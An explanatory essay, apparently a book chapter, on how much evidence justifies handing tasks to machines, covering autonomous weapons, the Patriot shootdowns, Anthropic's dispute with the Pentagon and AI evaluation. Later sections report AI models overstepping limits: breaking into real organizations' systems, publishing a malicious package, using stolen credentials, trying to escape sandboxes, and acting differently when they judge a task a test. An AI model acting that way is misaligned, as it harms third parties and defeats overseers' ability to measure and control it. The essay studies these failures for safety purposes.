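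Doctors are less likely than drivers to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose doctors pay for 2% of it because most injured patients never claim, while a software company pays for 50% of the harm its product causes because the software keeps a complete log of each decision. The software would have to cause one twenty-fifth as much harm as doctors for the company to owe the same amount. A company might therefore keep a medical system off the market at a level of safety that would be profitable in a car. An enforceable disclaimer would have the opposite effect, and could make it profitable to sell software that is more dangerous than a doctor.

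Liability in driving and medicine can't be compared directly, because fault and causation are harder to prove in medicine. Traffic law gives a court a fairly clear test for whether a car drove carelessly, but a malpractice case depends on what competent doctors do, which changes as they adopt new tools. When a car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, there is little doubt about what caused the injury. A patient who has a stroke after a prescription is renewed may never be able to show that the renewal caused it. A company that applied its driving threshold to medicine would therefore be relying on a legal system that seldom makes it pay for its mistakes.

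## What if opponents seek out failures, or the machine can tell it is being tested?

Predicting a car's safety from crash statistics means assuming that failures happen by chance and that the car drives the same way whether or not anyone is assessing it. Both assumptions are reasonable for a robotaxi. The first fails for an autonomous weapon, because an enemy studies it and tries to make it go wrong. The second can fail for a general-purpose software agent, which may act differently if it detects signs of a test. In either case, a long record without failures can be accurate and still be a poor predictor of future safety.

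### When someone is looking for the failure

Suppose a targeting program misidentifies 1 vehicle in 10,000, always because of a rare pattern of light and shadow on the roof. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 if it meets vehicles at random. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every truck, and the program will fail every time. The enemy raises the failure rate by changing the mix of situations the program meets, just as a move from easy roads to hard ones changes the mix for a self-driving car.

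The rule of three also applies to an opponent searching for failures. A tester who runs 30,000 random trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. An opponent who tries 30,000 random variations against a program with exactly that rate has a 95% chance of finding at least one that defeats it. The opponent needs only one, because it can be reused against every copy of the program.

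A better measure for such a machine is the effort needed to defeat it. Safes already have ratings based on how many minutes they withstand an attack with tools. A weapon could have a rating based on how long skilled testers with a stated budget take to find a failure they can reproduce. The rating would go out of date as attackers learned, and nobody could convert it into a number of failures per year without guessing how many people would attack.

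Driverless cars have faced a mild version of this problem. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilize a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its hood. The cars' earlier mileage could not be used to predict how often this would happen, because hardly anyone had tried it before.

### Arkin's argument for autonomous weapons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons, which resembles the case for driverless cars. He argues that soldiers break the laws of war, so machines that broke them less often would spare civilians. Arkin cites a 2006 survey by the American military in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report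 a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

Arkin argues that a machine feels no fear or anger and need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has identified its target. He designed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each proposed attack against the laws of war and the mission's orders, and block any that broke them. He claims only that such machines could eventually do better than soldiers, and he has supported a moratorium on deploying them until they do.

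The computer scientist Noel Sharkey replies that sensors cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians when both wear ordinary clothes. The law also forbids attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and Sharkey doubts that software can judge this. Better software could resolve both objections. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a different objection, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime that no person ordered or could have foreseen. Others hold that a person should make every decision to kill, however low the machine's failure rate.

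Arkin's human baseline is also weak. The survey measures what troops admitted, not unlawful killings per patrol, so the comparison has the same gap as in medicine. The comparison also leaves out the enemy's response. If a machine never fires near an ambulance, enemy fighters have a reason to travel in ambulances. Soldiers face the same illegal ruse, but some of them will notice that something is wrong, while a thousand copies of one program will probably all react the same way.

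### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automatic weapons can also kill the wrong people when nobody is trying to fool them. On March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defense battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a radar-seeking missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The jet's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. British investigators found the software's criteria too broad because they covered radar-seeking missiles from around the world instead of only the threat from Iraq. On April 2, another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

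Designers who want to stop every missile an enemy might fire have to let the software act on weaker signs of an attack, which puts friendly aircraft at more risk. How bad the Patriot's record looks depends on whether its mistakes are compared with the number of friendly flights or the number of targets. According to a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. But they engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Counting those missiles and the downed aircraft together, 2 of 11 targets were friendly. To bring that share below 1 in 100, the system would have had to make such a mistake less than once in 450,000 flights. In the heavy missile attacks it was designed for, the same error rate per flight would have produced a much smaller share of friendly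 targets.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires tests to provide sufficient confidence that autonomous weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. It does not ban these weapons or require a "human in the loop", and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted the same about the previous version. The directive does require designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

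Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The military must also watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing, and show that it can quickly reprogram a weapon that misbehaves. These rules require new evidence when conditions change, which suits a machine that faces opponents.

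The directive sets no maximum failure rate, though it makes one official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. In CNAS (2023), the analyst Paul Scharre noted that the 2012 version said testing would "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, and he called the new wording about sufficient confidence softer. The new wording is also more accurate, because no test can ensure how a weapon will perform against an enemy who is still adapting.

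Human Rights Watch (2023) criticizes a clause that lets the Pentagon waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. It also notes that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Supervised systems that defend bases against incoming missiles are exempt. The Patriot, which has killed friendly crews, seems to fit that description, so it could skip the senior review, though not the testing.

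### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and offered to help make the models more reliable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that earlier the same day the Pentagon's spokesman had said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes".

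In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation in August as unlawful retaliation, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the dissenting judge wrote that a contractor that openly enforces restrictions is not this kind of risk under the law. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

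Amodei feared that an autonomous weapon would endanger troops and civilians, while the Pentagon feared a model that would stop working mid-operation. Making one failure rarer can make the other more common, since a model that never refuses an order will also carry out the bad ones. The reported arguments include no measured rate for either failure. The court decided whether the Pentagon had acted reasonably and lawfully, which left the models' reliability unsettled. The question is becoming more urgent as the Pentagon plans a new command for autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the plans, which followed a proposal by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth two months earlier.

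### Machines that behave differently under test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test. In the laboratory the cars met the limits, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the rules allowed. More laboratory tests would not have exposed the discrepancy, because the cars would have passed those too. Researchers found it by measuring exhaust on the road.

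A language model can distinguish tests from real use without being programmed to, and recent models often identify a task as a likely test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does something harmful in 1 in 10,000 tasks that it identifies as likely tests and in 1 in 100 of the rest. If it identifies 90% of evaluations as likely tests, its measured rate of harm will be about 1 in 900. If it identifies only 5% of real tasks that way, its rate in use will be about 1 in 105, nearly nine times as high. Running more evaluations would make the measured rate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

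A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and a much fuller analysis. Each case happened during a security exercise in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercise and left a connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that the public versions have.

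In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up, but a fault in the setup kept it running. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran that moment.

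In July, Anthropic thought the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later re-ran parts of Mythos 5's session with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the earlier context, were much more likely to judge it real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

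The measured frequency of this behavior depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs, or one in 69 million, across the four incidents. Most of those transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. Anthropic then built simulated exercises to provoke the behavior by placing the only solution outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of the simulated runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Neither the search nor the simulations give the rate in ordinary work, which depends on how often an agent meets an impossible task with unclear limits. Anthropic says it does not know how often that happens.

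In every harmful run, the model had treated some part of the setting as fake. It was right in the simulations but wrong in the original incidents. Since it cannot always tell simulations from real use, we cannot call it safe on the grounds that it would do harm only in simulations.

Anthropic's tests before release had missed the problem. None had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises in respecting limits. The other version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

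Tests like these are good at finding faults, but a record of real work is better for estimating how often faults occur, because the cues in that work are roughly the same as those the model will encounter later. Waymo's crash record has this advantage because it comes from driving on public roads. A new software agent has no such record, so its first real tasks should be ones where failure would do little harm.

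### Right once, or right every time

An average score can hide failures even when nobody is attacking the machine and it cannot recognize the test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% (ranging from about 81% to 92%) when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

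Two machines with the same single-try score can fail in very different ways. Suppose one errs at random on 3% of attempts and the other always fails on the same 3% of tasks, so both score 97%. Over four tries at each task, the first will be right every time on only 89% of tasks, and the second on 97%. The owner of the second can find the tasks it fails and leave them to people, while the owner of the first would have to run it several times and compare the answers.

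The top models behaved more like the first machine, because with several tries they could solve every family of questions. But 73% of wrong answers across all the models involved visual perception, so a company could reasonably hand over text questions before questions with pictures.

A handover threshold should use the consistent score because handing over a task removes the person who would have noticed a bad answer and asked again. An unsupervised machine also has to cope with requests worded differently from the tester's, and often has to get many steps right in a row. If each step has a 97% chance of success and errors are independent, a 20-step job finishes without an error only 54% of the time. The single-try score is still right for calculating the average harm from separate, one-step tasks.

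Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already failed, so the 86% doesn't predict results in ordinary work, where such questions are less common. A company would have to measure consistency on the task it wants to hand over, and measure people the same way, since tired people sometimes make mistakes too.

### Handing work to coding agents

Programmers are already handing tasks to software agents, mostly without a formal threshold. In Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching for trouble.

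Each user was in effect setting a threshold from a private safety record. Such a record is incomplete, because users notice when a program crashes but may never learn of a security hole. Some organizations are now writing rules. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's guidance took effect in September.

A proper comparison would need a unit of exposure. If people and agents get changes of similar difficulty, completed changes are a better unit than lines of code, since an agent could improve its rate by writing more lines. Harm could mean an outage, lost data or a security hole. Many software teams already track the share of releases that cause a problem needing a fix, which could serve as the human baseline. A company could also assign similar tasks to people and agents at random, which would give it the fair comparison that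 Waymo's choice of roads prevents.

How much evidence the company needs depends on what it lets the agent do. The limits in this table are invented, and the last column applies the rule of three.

| What the agent may do | Likely harm from a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free tasks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose changes for a person to review | Wasted time | 1 in 10 | 30 |
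| Release changes that the company can reverse | A short outage | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Permanently delete customers' data | A loss nobody can repair | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

The table supports the common argument that people can hand over reversible, checkable work on weaker evidence than a long record. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its tasks wrong and automatic tests catch 95% of those errors. A caught error costs $20 to repair, and a missed one costs $2,000. The expected loss is about $6 per task, compared with $100 if nobody checks. If the agent saves $50 of a programmer's time on each task, the handover is worthwhile only with the checks. But if a missed error costs $1 million, the expected loss rises to about $2,500 per task even with the checks.

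The reply holds only if the checks work and the damage can be reversed. If the agent writes both the program and its tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. Coding agents also read files and web pages written by strangers, some of whom plant instructions to mislead the agents, so a safety record from work on a company's own files is weak evidence about work on the open internet. Some routine steps are also hard to undo. Publishing a software package is routine for programmers, and the author can delete the package later, but deleting it would not have undone the damage to the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered.

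A company that relies on reversibility must therefore keep the agent within reversible work. Anthropic tested whether agents stay within their limits by simulating programming jobs that an agent could not finish without leaving its sandbox, the closed area where it is supposed to stay. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Even for a model that never tried to get out in these tests, withholding the passwords for publishing and deleting is safer than relying on an instruction not to use them.
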